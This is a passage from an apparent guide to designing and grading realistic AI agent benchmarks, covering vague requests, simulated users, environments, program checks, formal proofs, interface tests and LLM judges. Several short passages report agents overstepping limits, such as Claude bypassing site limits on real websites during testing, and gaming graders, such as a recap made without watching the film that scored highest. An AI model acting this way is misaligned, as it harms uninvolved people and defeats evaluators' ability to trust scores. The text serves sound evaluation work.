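AM-Bench gives fairly strong evidence that missing information changes which agent scores best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models on the full tasks but came fourth and fifth on the average of the other versions. Crediting questions as described above did not change the order of the models. A team whose users write vague requests could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on a benchmark with complete instructions.

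#### Letting the agent ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask for missing information and get answers. They started from tasks that agents could already complete at least partly, used a language model to find pieces of information in each request, and deleted one or two of them. The agent could then question a simulated user, a language model that had been given the deleted information. The simulated user answered only questions about that information and otherwise told the agent to use its own judgement.

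On 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, five models solved 87% to 100% of the complete originals in at least one of three attempts. After the deletions, they solved 39% to 47%. When the models could ask the simulated user for help, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 78% and GPT-5.2 from 42% to 74%. Asking therefore recovered most of the loss, but not all of it.

These models are about a year old, and the size of the drop partly depends on how Pu and colleagues built this set. For half of it, they chose deletions after which every trial run had failed. The results show that asking can help a lot, but a company can't use them to estimate how much it loses through its own vague requests.

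The trial runs are useful to builders for another reason. Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened task and sorted the tasks by what happened:

- If every run failed, the deleted information was critical.
- If some runs succeeded and the results varied, agents were sometimes able to work around the gap.
- If every run succeeded, the information was easy to infer.
- If every run "failed" in the same way, the deletion may have created a different but valid task. Without its age limits, for instance, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a clear request for all users. A language model checks for such cases, and the builders throw them out.

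Of 233 shortened tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, 18 turned out to be new tasks, so grading them against the original answers would have been unfair. But this sorting depends on what current agents can do, and a professional who knows where to look may easily complete a task that agents always fail. Builders therefore need both the trial runs and a human check.

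Rewriting can also go wrong in simpler ways. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used GPT-5 to produce 1,500 shortened versions of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers read 50 of them to check that GPT-5 had removed the right information, kept the rest, and produced text that still looked like something a person would post on GitHub. Anyone who uses a language model to remove information should check a sample in the same way.

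Studies disagree on whether a vague phrase is worse than a complete omission. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while an obvious omission may prompt them to ask a question. In AM-Bench, omissions did more damage than ambiguity in all three categories. For goals, however, ambiguity did more damage in the estimates that give agents credit for asking questions, so the disagreement may depend largely on whether anybody answers the agent's questions.

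#### What a simulated user should know and say

A benchmark in which the agent has nobody to ask should not grade requirements that only a colleague knows. Adding a simulated user solves this problem but brings new choices that affect the score. (Some benchmarks, such as SWE-CoWork, simulate colleagues too.)

One design choice is how much a question seems to burden the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting beside it to answer or that the user was a busy executive. Over the same number of runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The share of intermediate goals it reached rose by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. A benchmark's description of the user's availability should therefore match the real job, and the number of questions should be reported next to the score. GPT-5.2 asked questions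 in 97% of its runs on MCP-Atlas, which a real user might find tiresome.

Test builders also choose how much the simulated user knows. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), a model could ask up to three or ten questions before writing a formal specification of a program, and the answers drew on the reference solution. The paper cautions that its gains may not carry over to human developers, who don't have a finished solution to consult. A simulated user with perfect knowledge shows what an agent could gain from ideal answers, so builders should also test with one who, like a real client, doesn't know all the answers.

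The choice of hidden preferences also affects what a test measures. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 240 smartphone tasks whose instructions range from step-by-step directions to "Order a hamburger meal". Whenever the instruction omits a setting, the correct value is never the app's default, so if the app offers ordinary Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. This stops an agent from passing by luck and makes AmbiBench a good test of whether agents ask about missing details. However, it is a poor estimate of how often agents satisfy people, since many users would be happy with the default. A benchmark meant to measure satisfaction should take its hidden preferences from real orders, including those that match the default.

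### Mixed and conflicting files

Production tasks also scatter information across files. In AlphaEval, an agent may have to connect facts from several documents, some of them scans. Besides the PDFs and data files, Lu and colleagues report that about 25% of tasks involve plain or formatted text and 12% code or configuration files. The four shares add up to 100%, so they probably count each task once, by its main format. The benchmark as a whole is varied, but the shares don't measure how many tasks require an agent to combine formats.

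A folder full of different files doesn't prove that the agent needs them. The answer might be in the request, or in one spreadsheet that makes the rest decorative. Builders can find out with some cheap experiments, repeating each run a few times because agents vary:

- Remove one file at a time. If the score stays the same, the agent didn't need that file or could guess what was in it.
- Change one fact in a file, such as a price, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.
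- Replace a scan with accurate typed text. An improvement means that the agent had trouble reading the scan and not with the work itself.
- Put all the relevant facts into one clean document. The gain shows how much of the difficulty comes from finding and combining them.

A file that fails the removal test may still belong in the task, because real folders contain irrelevant material and ignoring it is part of the job. But the builder should know which files are distractions and shouldn't describe the task as requiring every file.

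Conflicts between files need more care, because the builder has to know which source should take precedence and why a professional would agree. Professionals know without instructions that a signed contract normally overrides an earlier draft. But if two undated price lists conflict and nothing in the files or the field decides between them, a fair grader should accept either price as long as the agent points out the conflict, or the task should provide someone to ask. The full version of AM-Bench's sales-report task identifies the authoritative data source. The ambiguous version only mentions the available sources, so the agent has to guess unless something in the workspace identifies the right one.

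Facts can be hard to interpret even when the sources agree on them. One of AlphaEval's investment tasks involves a healthcare platform that reaches 20,000 users but has only 70 core users. The agent has to judge whether the larger number is evidence of real demand. Simplifying the notes to a single user figure would remove the need for the judgement that the investor wants.

### Requests that arrive over several messages

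The requests discussed so far have each been a single message, but people often work with an agent in a conversation. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent inside JetBrains programming tools. About half of the sessions contained one user message, and a third contained at least three. First messages averaged 31 words, and later ones were shorter.

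A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 messages into 16 types. Bug fixes and new features made up about 45% of them, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The other messages asked for things such as explanations, plans and reviews, and users switched between these within a session. The labels are rough, since three models agreed on only 76% of them and there was no human-labelled set to check them against. Still, the gap is too large for labelling errors to explain easily.

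#### How SWE-TaskFlow changes a benchmark

Slinko and colleagues then built SWE-TaskFlow, a method for turning existing coding tasks into conversations while keeping their tests. A language model splits each task's issue into three messages that the agent receives in order. Together, the messages must contain every original requirement and nothing new, and the agent must be able to act on each one as it arrives. After these and other checks, 700 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro remained.

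The method can also add up to three questions about how the code works. Each has a hidden reference answer, and a script has to confirm beforehand that the code contains the evidence for that answer. The questions must not give away the solution.

To decide how many questions to add and where, Slinko and colleagues compare the resulting conversations with real ones on three distributions: session length, message type, and which type follows which. They measure the difference between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Subtracting each divergence from 1 gives three similarities, S_L, S_T and S_R, and the overall score is

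100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3).

Splitting alone scored 59.6, and adding well-placed questions raised the score to 77.8. The original one-message tasks score zero only because the target consists of sessions with at least three messages. In half of the sessions in the JetBrains sample, the user sent a single message.

#### What the pilot found

In the pilot, four models attempted all 700 tasks three times, with each request given both as one message and as three. Splitting the request roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeated runs. Adding the questions raised the cost slightly more and also made no consistent difference to success rates.

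The language model may have changed the meaning of the issues when it split them. To separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of sending the parts one by one, Slinko and colleagues also sent the three rewritten parts together in one message. They ran this control only once for each of three models, so small differences may be due to chance.

This result fits well with the experiments on missing information. In SWE-TaskFlow everything the agent needs arrives eventually, and success barely changes. In AM-Bench and LHAW it may never arrive, and success collapses. Delay alone seems to do much less harm than absence, at least on these tasks. (Slinko and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Laban and colleagues on short coding exercises, where gradual disclosure did change performance.)

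However, the pilot's user messages are fixed in advance, so the user never complains about a mistake or changes their mind after seeing a draft. Real clients do both, and some also send new material halfway through a project, which DeliverBench includes. A simulated user that reacts to the agent's work can test how the agent handles complaints and changes of mind, but two agents may then receive different messages, which makes their results harder to compare. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed set of conversations for routine comparisons and a smaller set with a reactive user.

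Slinko and colleagues conclude that builders should measure their own users' conversations and match them, since three public collections of coding sessions differed from the JetBrains sample and from one another. The pilot supports this advice for teams that care about cost. Teams that only want to know which model solves more tasks have less reason to follow it. Measuring is fairly easy because it requires only the users' messages, not the code or the agent's replies.

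### Sandbox, simulation or live system

The environment determines which of these realistic conditions a test can include. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the files and tools a task needs. A simulated environment adds imitations of the outside services or people the agent would deal with. In a live environment, the agent works with the real systems.

A sandbox is the best default for work on files because every run can start from the same state and mistakes do no harm outside it. Lu and colleagues use one for AlphaEval, with fixed versions of the agent products. They also list the environment as an unsolved problem, because production agents work inside rich company software that is difficult to reproduce. Copying old files may not be enough. Jha and colleagues report that error logs at Meta disappear quickly and that company policy may forbid running outdated code near production services.

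Simulation makes sense when the task involves actions that a sandbox can't contain, like sending an email or placing an order. It also lets a builder safely give the agent a chance to misbehave. AM-Bench's tasks include tools that can access protected information, and the environment logs whether the agent uses them. But a simulation only behaves in ways its builder thought of. For example, a simulated supplier that always replies promptly in perfect English will make purchasing look easier than it is.

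Tests on live systems keep all the real complications but are hard to grade. AmbiBench uses live apps on phones or emulators, and scripts first log in and empty the shopping carts so that every run starts the same way. The apps' content, including adverts, still changes between runs, so fixed checks of the final screen are unreliable. Sun and colleagues instead use language models to judge recordings of the runs.

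The larger problem with live access is that mistakes can affect people who never agreed to be in a test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). If a leading AI developer couldn't reliably keep its own model within bounds during testing, a small company shouldn't assume that telling an agent to be careful will be enough.

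Most teams can do without live access for routine tests. An agent doing web research can work from saved pages, which also keeps the reference answers from going out of date between runs. For the few tests that need a live system, a team can use test accounts on services it controls and have a person approve every action that changes something. Manual approval is too slow for hundreds of tasks, but a couple of dozen runs may be enough to show whether the sandbox leaves out something important.

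## Grading with programs: reference answers, rule checks, formal verification and interface tests

A program can grade a deliverable if someone can specify in advance exactly what makes it correct. SWE-bench and Harvest use fail-to-pass tests to grade code changes. Other kinds of work need different checks, and Lu and colleagues report that every AlphaEval task combines at least two kinds. Programs can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but they only check conditions someone thought to write down.

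| Method | What it checks | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The output matches a known answer | Extracting figures, sorting, choosing from a list |
| Rule check | The output meets a set of written conditions | Purchasing, scheduling, calculations |
| Formal verification | A proof shows that code meets its specification for every input | Small, critical pieces of software |
| Interface test | A running application responds correctly to clicks and typing | Websites and apps |

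### Reference answers

In AlphaEval's hiring task, where the agent picks six of 24 candidates for an internship, the grader compares the picks with the company's real shortlist, using three measures. Precision is the share of the agent's picks that are on the shortlist. Recall is the share of the shortlist that the agent picked. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

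F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If the rules let an agent pick all 24 candidates, it would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.25 and its F1 only 0.4.

The real shortlist apparently also has six names, although Lu and colleagues don't say so explicitly. If it does, precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of matches divided by six. The pass mark is 0.6, so an agent needs at least four matches (0.67) to pass, since three give only 0.5.

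An agent that picked at random would get 1.5 matches on average, because each pick has a six in 24 chance of being right. Its expected F1 would be 0.25, so an F1 of 0.3 is hardly any evidence that an agent learned something from the résumés. A pass is good evidence, because random picking would reach four matches less than 2% of the time.

This makes AlphaEval's low human resources scores look even weaker. The best configuration, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.91 out of 100, and the average was 30.0. That average would be only 5 points better than guessing if all 11 tasks in the domain had a chance level of 25, but the other ten may have different numbers of candidates and places, and so different chance levels. One configuration scored 20.18, which suggests that some chance levels are lower or that some runs produced no usable answer.

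Benchmark builders can correct for guessing. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVBench*, a set of video-editing tasks, do this when an agent has to choose the right clip for each slot in a storyboard. If r is the share of correct choices and c is the share expected by chance, the score is

(r − c) / (1 − c).

Random choice then scores 0 on average and a perfect answer scores 1. With three candidate clips per slot, the best agent's score of 0.38 means it chose correctly about 59% of the time. In the hiring task, four matches would score 0.56 instead of 0.67. The correction is most useful when a benchmark averages tasks that differ in how easy they are to guess.

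#### Are past hiring decisions a sound reference?

The company made the shortlist for its own purposes, which makes it better than a ranking that a researcher or a language model invented for the test. But it shows whom the company interviewed, not who would have done the job well. The recruiters may also have known things that aren't in the résumés, such as who was available. If they were prejudiced against some applicants, an agent scores higher by copying that prejudice.

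Because the number of places is fixed, the grader also counts it as an error to choose the seventh-best candidate over the sixth, though the two may be practically as good as each other. A company could reduce this problem by asking its recruiters to sort all 24 candidates into "must interview", "acceptable" and "no". The grader would then penalise only leaving out a "must interview" candidate or picking a "no".

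So the shortlist is a reasonable reference if the company wants an agent to choose as its recruiters do, but a weak one if it wants the best interns. Later job performance would be more relevant to finding the best interns, but the company has that data only for the people it hired.

Reference answers work best for questions of fact, such as the revenue figure in an annual report. The grader still has to recognise "$1.2 million" and "1,200,000 dollars" as the same answer. But a grader that searches for the right number anywhere in a report will also pass a report that lists three contradictory numbers. Asking for key figures in a separate file with a fixed format is safer, provided the request describes the format.

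### Rule checks

When many outputs are acceptable, or the builder can describe a good answer more easily than list it, a rule check tests the output against written conditions. In AlphaEval's main procurement task, the agent receives the catalogue of 2,000 circuit boards and has to choose a combination that meets every technical requirement at the lowest total cost. Ties in cost go to the combination with fewer boards, then to the one with lower board IDs, so there is only one best answer.

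The agent returns a list with the ID, quantity, unit price and subtotal for each board. A careful grader for this task would work as follows:

1. Look up every board in the catalogue and recalculate the total, so that a made-up price can't help the agent.
2. Check that the boards together meet each requirement.
3. Compare the total with the known lowest cost.

The last step catches answers that work but waste money. For example, if a system needs 16 input channels, two eight-channel boards at $300 each would meet the requirement, but one 16-channel board at $550 would be cheaper.

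Lu and colleagues score the core procurement tasks as pass or fail, arguing that purchasing decisions allow no errors. This is convincing for the technical requirements, since a machine that lacks a required input channel doesn't work, but less so for cost, because any buyer would prefer a list that costs 1% too much to one that costs 30% too much. The grader could instead fail any list that misses a requirement and score the rest by dividing the lowest cost by the agent's cost. The two small boards would then score 0.92.

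The builder also has to be sure that the "lowest cost" is the lowest. Nobody can try every combination of 2,000 boards, but optimisation software can often find the cheapest valid combination and prove that it is the cheapest. If the reference is only the best list an expert found, an agent may find a cheaper one, so the grader should send any cheaper valid list to a person instead of marking it wrong. If the requirements contradict each other, no valid list exists, and the grader has to accept an answer that says so.

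Rule checks mostly miss rules that nobody told the builder. If the company stopped buying from one supplier but never wrote this down, a list full of that supplier's boards will pass.

#### When one wrong date makes the rest wrong

In AlphaEval's clinical visit-window tasks, the grader checks the agent's dates, the permitted windows and the explanation of how a moved visit affects later ones.

For example, suppose the first treatment is on 1 March and each later visit is due 21 days after the previous one, give or take three days. The second visit is then due on 22 March, with a window from 19 to 25 March, and the third on 12 April. If the patient comes on 24 March instead, the third visit moves to 14 April. An agent that wrongly starts from 2 March will get every later date wrong by one day, even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct.

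If an agent gets the starting date wrong, a grader that compares each date with the reference will count that one mistake many times. The grader could instead recalculate the expected dates from the agent's own starting date, as a maths teacher does when marking follow-on errors. The agent would then lose credit only for the first mistake.

The strict method is better for deciding whether a hospital can use the output, because a wrong appointment date is unusable even if the arithmetic behind it is consistent. The forgiving method better shows what the agent can do and what the developers should fix. Running both takes little extra work, but only the strict result should decide whether the agent passes.

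### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property for every possible input, with a computer checking the proof. This is much stronger than testing. A test of a banking program might create account 17 in an empty ledger and check that its balance is zero. A proof can show that every new account starts with a balance of zero, whatever its number and whatever is already in the ledger. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into the code that runs (the implementation), a statement of what the code must do (the specification), and a proof that the code meets the specification.

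AlphaEval lists formal verification among its methods, with 25 tasks under "math proof" and two under "code/logic". The tasks come from healthcare, finance and procurement, and the published descriptions mention arithmetic, dates and constraints but no theorems or proof checker. The grading appears to use rule checks, which can confirm one patient's dates but don't prove that the agent will get other patients' dates right.

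The label "formal verification" is more of a problem than the grading, because it could lead readers to expect guarantees that AlphaEval may not offer. A finished list of circuit boards has no inputs to vary, so the buyer only needs a thorough check of that list.

#### Grading with real proofs

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) grades agents with machine-checked proofs. It adapts 43 software projects, 30 of them from Python, to Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The projects contain 2,705 specifications, including one about new bank accounts. In the main version of the test, the agent has to write the code and prove that it meets every specification.

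The grader starts with a fresh version of the project and adds only the parts the agent was allowed to write, so the agent can't make a specification easier. Lean then checks the proofs. The grader also rejects proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions. A set of rules and an LLM judge check for tricks that make a proof trivial, so part of the grading still depends on a language model.

GPT-5.5 in Codex, at its highest effort setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. It proved 87.3% of the specifications, but Ye and colleagues count a project as complete only if the agent proves all of its specifications, because any gap could hide a bug. Each run lasted at most 90 minutes, and some weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested and would probably do better.

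*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system verified 725 of the 782 programs in an existing benchmark for Dafny, another language for verified programs. Agents' limited ability to write proofs is therefore becoming a less important reason to avoid grading by formal verification, and the specifications are the harder problem.

#### A proof is only as good as its specification

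*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, and found that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. A program can be correctly proved to satisfy one of these specifications and still do the wrong thing.

CLEVER also asks agents to write their own specification from an English description and prove that it is equivalent to the reference. This can fail a good specification, because the description may allow a reasonable reading that differs from the reference, as it did for 13 further problems. In one run of Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the agent judged 147 of its specifications valid, but only 59 passed. Sosso and colleagues checked Claude's work by hand for obvious errors, so 147 is probably close to the true number.

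Vero reduces this problem by letting agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy. Such proofs exposed several errors while Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark. They can't expose a specification that can be satisfied but describes the wrong behavior, so people still have to read the specifications.

Specifications also omit some requirements. In Vero, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. Their proofs were still valid because no specification covered speed. Breen and colleagues likewise found that success at verification and success on ordinary tests measure different things. A team should therefore run ordinary tests on verified code too.

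The verified code can also differ from the code that customers use. Most companies don't write their software in Lean, and if a language model translates the code for verification, it may change what the code does. The proof would then apply to a slightly different program. *AutoSpec* (2026) avoids this by mechanically translating programs into Lean from Rust, a widely used language.

#### Which production work can be specified this way

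Vero covers smart contracts, distributed systems, data structures, and security-critical data parsing and encoding. It includes little concurrent software, because those specifications are hard to translate into Lean. In ordinary business software, the best candidates for formal verification are small parts with exact rules, where mistakes are expensive. A bank could require proof that a transfer never changes the total amount of money, and a software company could require proof that no customer can read another customer's records.

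AlphaEval's clinical partner could also use formal verification. It could ask an agent for a program that calculates dates for any patient, with a proof that the program follows the visit rules, instead of asking for one patient's dates. This would take more work at first, but the partner would no longer need to check the arithmetic for each patient. Nobody can write a complete specification for résumé screening or market research, and a proof about the parts that are easy to specify would be of little use.

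### Interface tests

An application can look finished even though its buttons do nothing. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 coding-agent systems build apps from design documents and found unresponsive controls in 90.1% of the web apps they audited. A grader can easily miss such faults when looking at a screenshot or reading the code, so it has to use the app.

It usually does so with a headless browser, which is a web browser that a program controls and that has no visible window. AlphaEval uses one to grade its software engineering tasks. In one of them, the agent builds a poetry app from a 200-line requirements document, and the grader scores ten weighted points. A typical interface test works like this:

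1. A script builds the app in a clean container, loads the sample data and starts the app.
2. The browser opens the first page and logs in if necessary.
3. The test script finds a button or text field, clicks or types, and waits for the page to respond. In the poetry app, it might write a post in the community forum and press the button to publish it.
4. The script checks the result. It could reload the page and see whether the post is still there.
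5. It records a pass or a fail, resets the data and starts the next test.

The hard part of scripting an interface test is finding the right button. If the script looks for "Publish" and the agent labelled the button "Post", a working app fails. The benchmark's builder can prevent this by specifying the labels and the internal names of page elements in the task, but real customers don't write requests like that. Some benchmarks therefore replace the fixed script with a language model that reads the page to find where to click. One is *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), in which agents build whole applications.

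#### How often model-driven testers are wrong

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how reliable these testers are. In this benchmark, coding agents build 32 web apps through ten requests each. After each request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries out written tests in a browser and grades each one as a pass, partial pass or fail. Engineers then judged 300 of these tests without seeing the model's grades.

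| Engineers' verdict | Model: pass | Model: partial | Model: fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (212) | 204 | 4 | 4 |
| Partial (26) | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Fail (62) | 7 | 7 | 48 |

The model failed only 2% of the features that worked but passed 11% of those that didn't. The true error rates may be higher, because the engineers mostly relied on the model's own screenshots and recorded actions. In the 39 cases where the screenshots weren't enough, the engineers opened the app themselves and agreed with the model only 38.5% of the time. Some disagreement was to be expected in these unclear cases, but a team that audits its tester should also open the app for a random sample.

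The errors also affected some kinds of test more than others. On tests of whether a new feature worked with an older one, the engineers' scores averaged 0.72 and the model's averaged 0.77. On tests of new features alone, both averaged about 0.77. In this sample, the model's lenient grading hid the extra difficulty of making features work together, which Nukrai and colleagues identify as a central weakness of coding agents.

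EvoWeb also graded the same apps with three other models. The ranking of the coding agents hardly changed, but the average main score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.58 with Sonnet 4.6 to 0.46 with the strictest alternative. So EvoWeb can be used to compare coding agents, but its scores are a less reliable measure of how much of each app works. Scores from different months may not be comparable if the tester changed.

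The software around the tester makes a difference too. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025) reports that a specialised testing agent's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human assessments, compared with 0.58 for a general browser agent. (A high correlation can still hide leniency, because a tester that adds the same amount to every score would correlate perfectly.)

EvoWeb's tests leave out hovering, dragging, sliders and keyboard navigation because the browser agent only supports clicking and typing. An app that can't be used without a mouse could therefore get full marks. A team that needs these interactions to work should test them with fixed scripts or by hand.

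#### Testers that have to find the faults themselves

The EvoWeb tester is given instructions on what to try and what should happen. Testers do much worse without these instructions. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 generated web apps and the requests used to generate them, and asked them to write their own checklists and find the faults. Between 22% and 35% of the faults the models reported were real (precision), and the models reported between 15% and 33% of the real faults (recall).

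Many false alarms occurred because the models decided that a feature was broken before a slow page had finished updating. They missed faults partly because they tended to assume that a feature worked unless something clearly went wrong. They also overlooked more than a third of the items on the human checklists. When Kong and colleagues gave the models those checklists, GPT-5.1's recall rose from 33% to 63%.

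*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web apps and gave each tester 300 actions to find them, with no checklist. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the faults. The same model in a simple harness found 42.1%, and the other models found between 6.3% and 27.4%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones are better.

Claude Code had the affected part of the app on its screen for almost 95% of the faults, so it mostly missed faults because it didn't trigger or recognise them. For example, when a converter in one app turned 421 into the Roman numeral for 420, a tester noted that it worked normally. Combining the results of all seven testers would still have left 18 faults undetected.

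Grading therefore works best when the builder writes down the actions and expected results and uses a model only to navigate the page. Fixed scripts are better for a few critical steps, such as logging in or paying, where the builder can specify the labels. A tester that explores freely can help find extra bugs, but a person should confirm its reports before they affect a score.

### Testing the grader

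All of these graders are software and have bugs of their own. Cao and colleagues test theirs by submitting work that should get full marks and work that tries to get marks it doesn't deserve. In one of their tasks, the agent has to repair a damaged video, and the grader gives zero to anyone who hands the damaged video back unchanged. A team building its own grader should try at least these submissions:

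- an expert's correct result
- another correct result in an unusual but permitted form
- an empty file
- the input files, returned unchanged
- a good result with one serious mistake

If the grader gives any of them the wrong verdict, the team should fix the grader before testing agents. Reviewing tests that no agent passes also helps, since those tests may be impossible. Nukrai and colleagues checked for impossible tests by combining the runs of their five strongest coding models, and found that every test had at least two runs with full marks.

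For interface tests, a team can borrow the method behind GUITAR-Bench. Wang and colleagues used a language model to add small faults to working apps, based on patterns from real bug fixes. They then repeated the same clicks in both versions to confirm that the fault appeared only in the altered one. A team could plant 20 faults in an app it knows well and count how many its tester catches, then run the tester on the original to look for false alarms. Somebody still has to read the reports on the original, because it may contain real bugs.

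## Grading with rubrics, LLM judges and human experts

An investor who reads a ten-page research report usually forms one overall opinion of it, which no program can reproduce. To grade hundreds of reports consistently, a builder has to break that opinion into a rubric that other people or a language model can apply. AlphaEval uses rubrics for 49 of its 94 tasks, including all of its finance, healthcare and technology research work.

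### From an overall opinion to a rubric

A useful criterion states what the deliverable must contain, which file to check, what evidence decides whether the criterion is met and how much it counts. The criteria in *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) have these four parts. In this benchmark, agents carry out 11 long professional projects, such as financial due diligence and contract drafting. Experts in each field supplied the materials and reviewed the rubrics.

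One of these projects shows why the evidence matters. The client corrected a payment for 2026 from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). An agent running the model GLM 5.2 put the correct amount in its change note but left the old one in the spending schedule, where it still fed the calculations. Suppose the rubric contained the criterion "The workbook takes the client's correction into account". A judge who found the change note might well pass it. A builder could rewrite the criterion like this:

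- Requirement: the capital-expenditure schedule gives the 2026 payment as 4,249.2.
- File: the latest version of the workbook.
- Evidence: the client's message and the cell in the schedule. A mention in the change note is not enough.
- Weight: 8 out of 10, because later calculations depend on this number.

The rubric should have a separate criterion for whether the totals have changed accordingly. Otherwise a judge has to decide how to grade a result where the payment is right and the totals are wrong.

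Subjective qualities are harder to turn into checks. Cao and colleagues trained their video-editing experts by having them rewrite phrases like "good pacing" and "strong story arc" as yes-or-no questions. Each question had to be based on the client's brief and answerable from the source video or the submitted files. It could not depend on anything the task's author had in mind but never wrote down. They rewrote or removed any criterion that came down to taste, where two edits were plausible and the brief gave no reason to prefer one. The final set had 1,069 criteria for 36 tasks, or about 30 per task.

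Rubrics can also contain penalties. DeliverBench gives each criterion for the final delivery a weight between 1 and 10 and subtracts points for certain failures. Some failures are "fatal" and reduce the whole project's score to zero. Penalties are useful for errors that make a deliverable harmful, such as presenting a provisional finding as an authorised decision. A rubric shouldn't both reward a correct figure and penalise a wrong one, since that counts the same mistake twice.

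The agent shouldn't see the rubric. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, warns that a system with access to the criteria can target the keywords in them instead of doing good work.

### What splitting quality into parts loses

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that experts judge quality as a whole and that dividing it into checkable parts inevitably loses information. For example, a rubric might replace "good pacing" in a trailer with "no shot lasts longer than six seconds". A dull trailer made of short shots would pass, while one that held a shot for ten seconds to build tension would fail.

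A similar case in Cao and colleagues' benchmark involved a task that asked for a 60-second recap of a short comedy film. Without looking at any frames, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the narration from the brief alone, cut four clips from the film at fixed times, and generated background music from three sine waves. This was the highest-scoring attempt at any of the 36 tasks that turn a long video into a short one, and human experts had graded the subjective criteria.

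Criteria for the whole deliverable catch some problems that criteria for single files miss. DeliverBench has 313 criteria on whether files agree with each other and 172 on whether the complete package is ready to hand over. In a forensic investigation, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.8 out of 100 for its individual files and 100 for their consistency, but only 60 for the package, because it hadn't made clear enough which authorisations were still open or in what order the client should review and issue the report.

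Nobody can list every way a report can disappoint a client, so a builder should also ask an expert one overall question about a sample of the outputs, such as "Would you send this to the client?" If the expert rejects work that scored high on the rubric, the rubric lacks a criterion or gives one too little weight.

### LLM judges and agent judges

The simplest LLM judge makes one call to a language model. The model receives the request, the deliverable and one or more criteria, and returns a pass or fail for each criterion, ideally with a short reason. This is cheap and works well for text. But a spreadsheet or slide deck usually has to be converted to plain text first, which can remove formulas, charts and layout.

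An agent judge can use tools to examine the files itself. DeliverBench uses GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, as its agent judge. To check the corrected payment, an agent judge can open the workbook, find the schedule, read the cell and follow the formulas that use it. It could also run code or compare a figure in a report with its source. An ordinary program, rather than the language model, then applies the weights and penalties.

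Agent judges cost more and take longer than a single LLM call, particularly with hundreds of criteria per project. They are worth the money when the evidence is in several files or only appears when somebody uses the deliverable. A single call is enough for a question like "Does the report name at least three competitors?"

### Testing the judge against experts

AlphaEval's judge is Claude Opus 4.6. To validate it, Lu and colleagues used the outputs of five configurations on 20 tasks, which gave 1,000 decisions on individual criteria. Two experts, one strict and one lenient, independently judged the same criteria.

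| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Strict expert and lenient expert | 84.7% | 0.691 |
| Strict expert and judge | 85.0% | 0.697 |
| Lenient expert and judge | 89.7% | 0.780 |

Some of this agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned passes at random but kept its own overall pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

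Lu and colleagues don't give p_e, but it follows from the other two numbers. For the strict expert and the judge,

p_e = (0.850 − 0.697) / (1 − 0.697) ≈ 0.50.

So chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and the judge and the expert achieved roughly 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A chance level of 50% suggests that they passed about half of the criteria. If both had passed 90% of the criteria, chance agreement would have been 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.17.

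Another point in the judge's favor is that it rarely contradicted both experts. All three graders agreed on 79.7% of the decisions, which leaves 203 disagreements. Because every decision was a pass or a fail, each disagreement set one grader against the other two. The percentages imply that this grader was the strict expert 100 times, the lenient expert 53 times and the judge 50 times (5% of all decisions).

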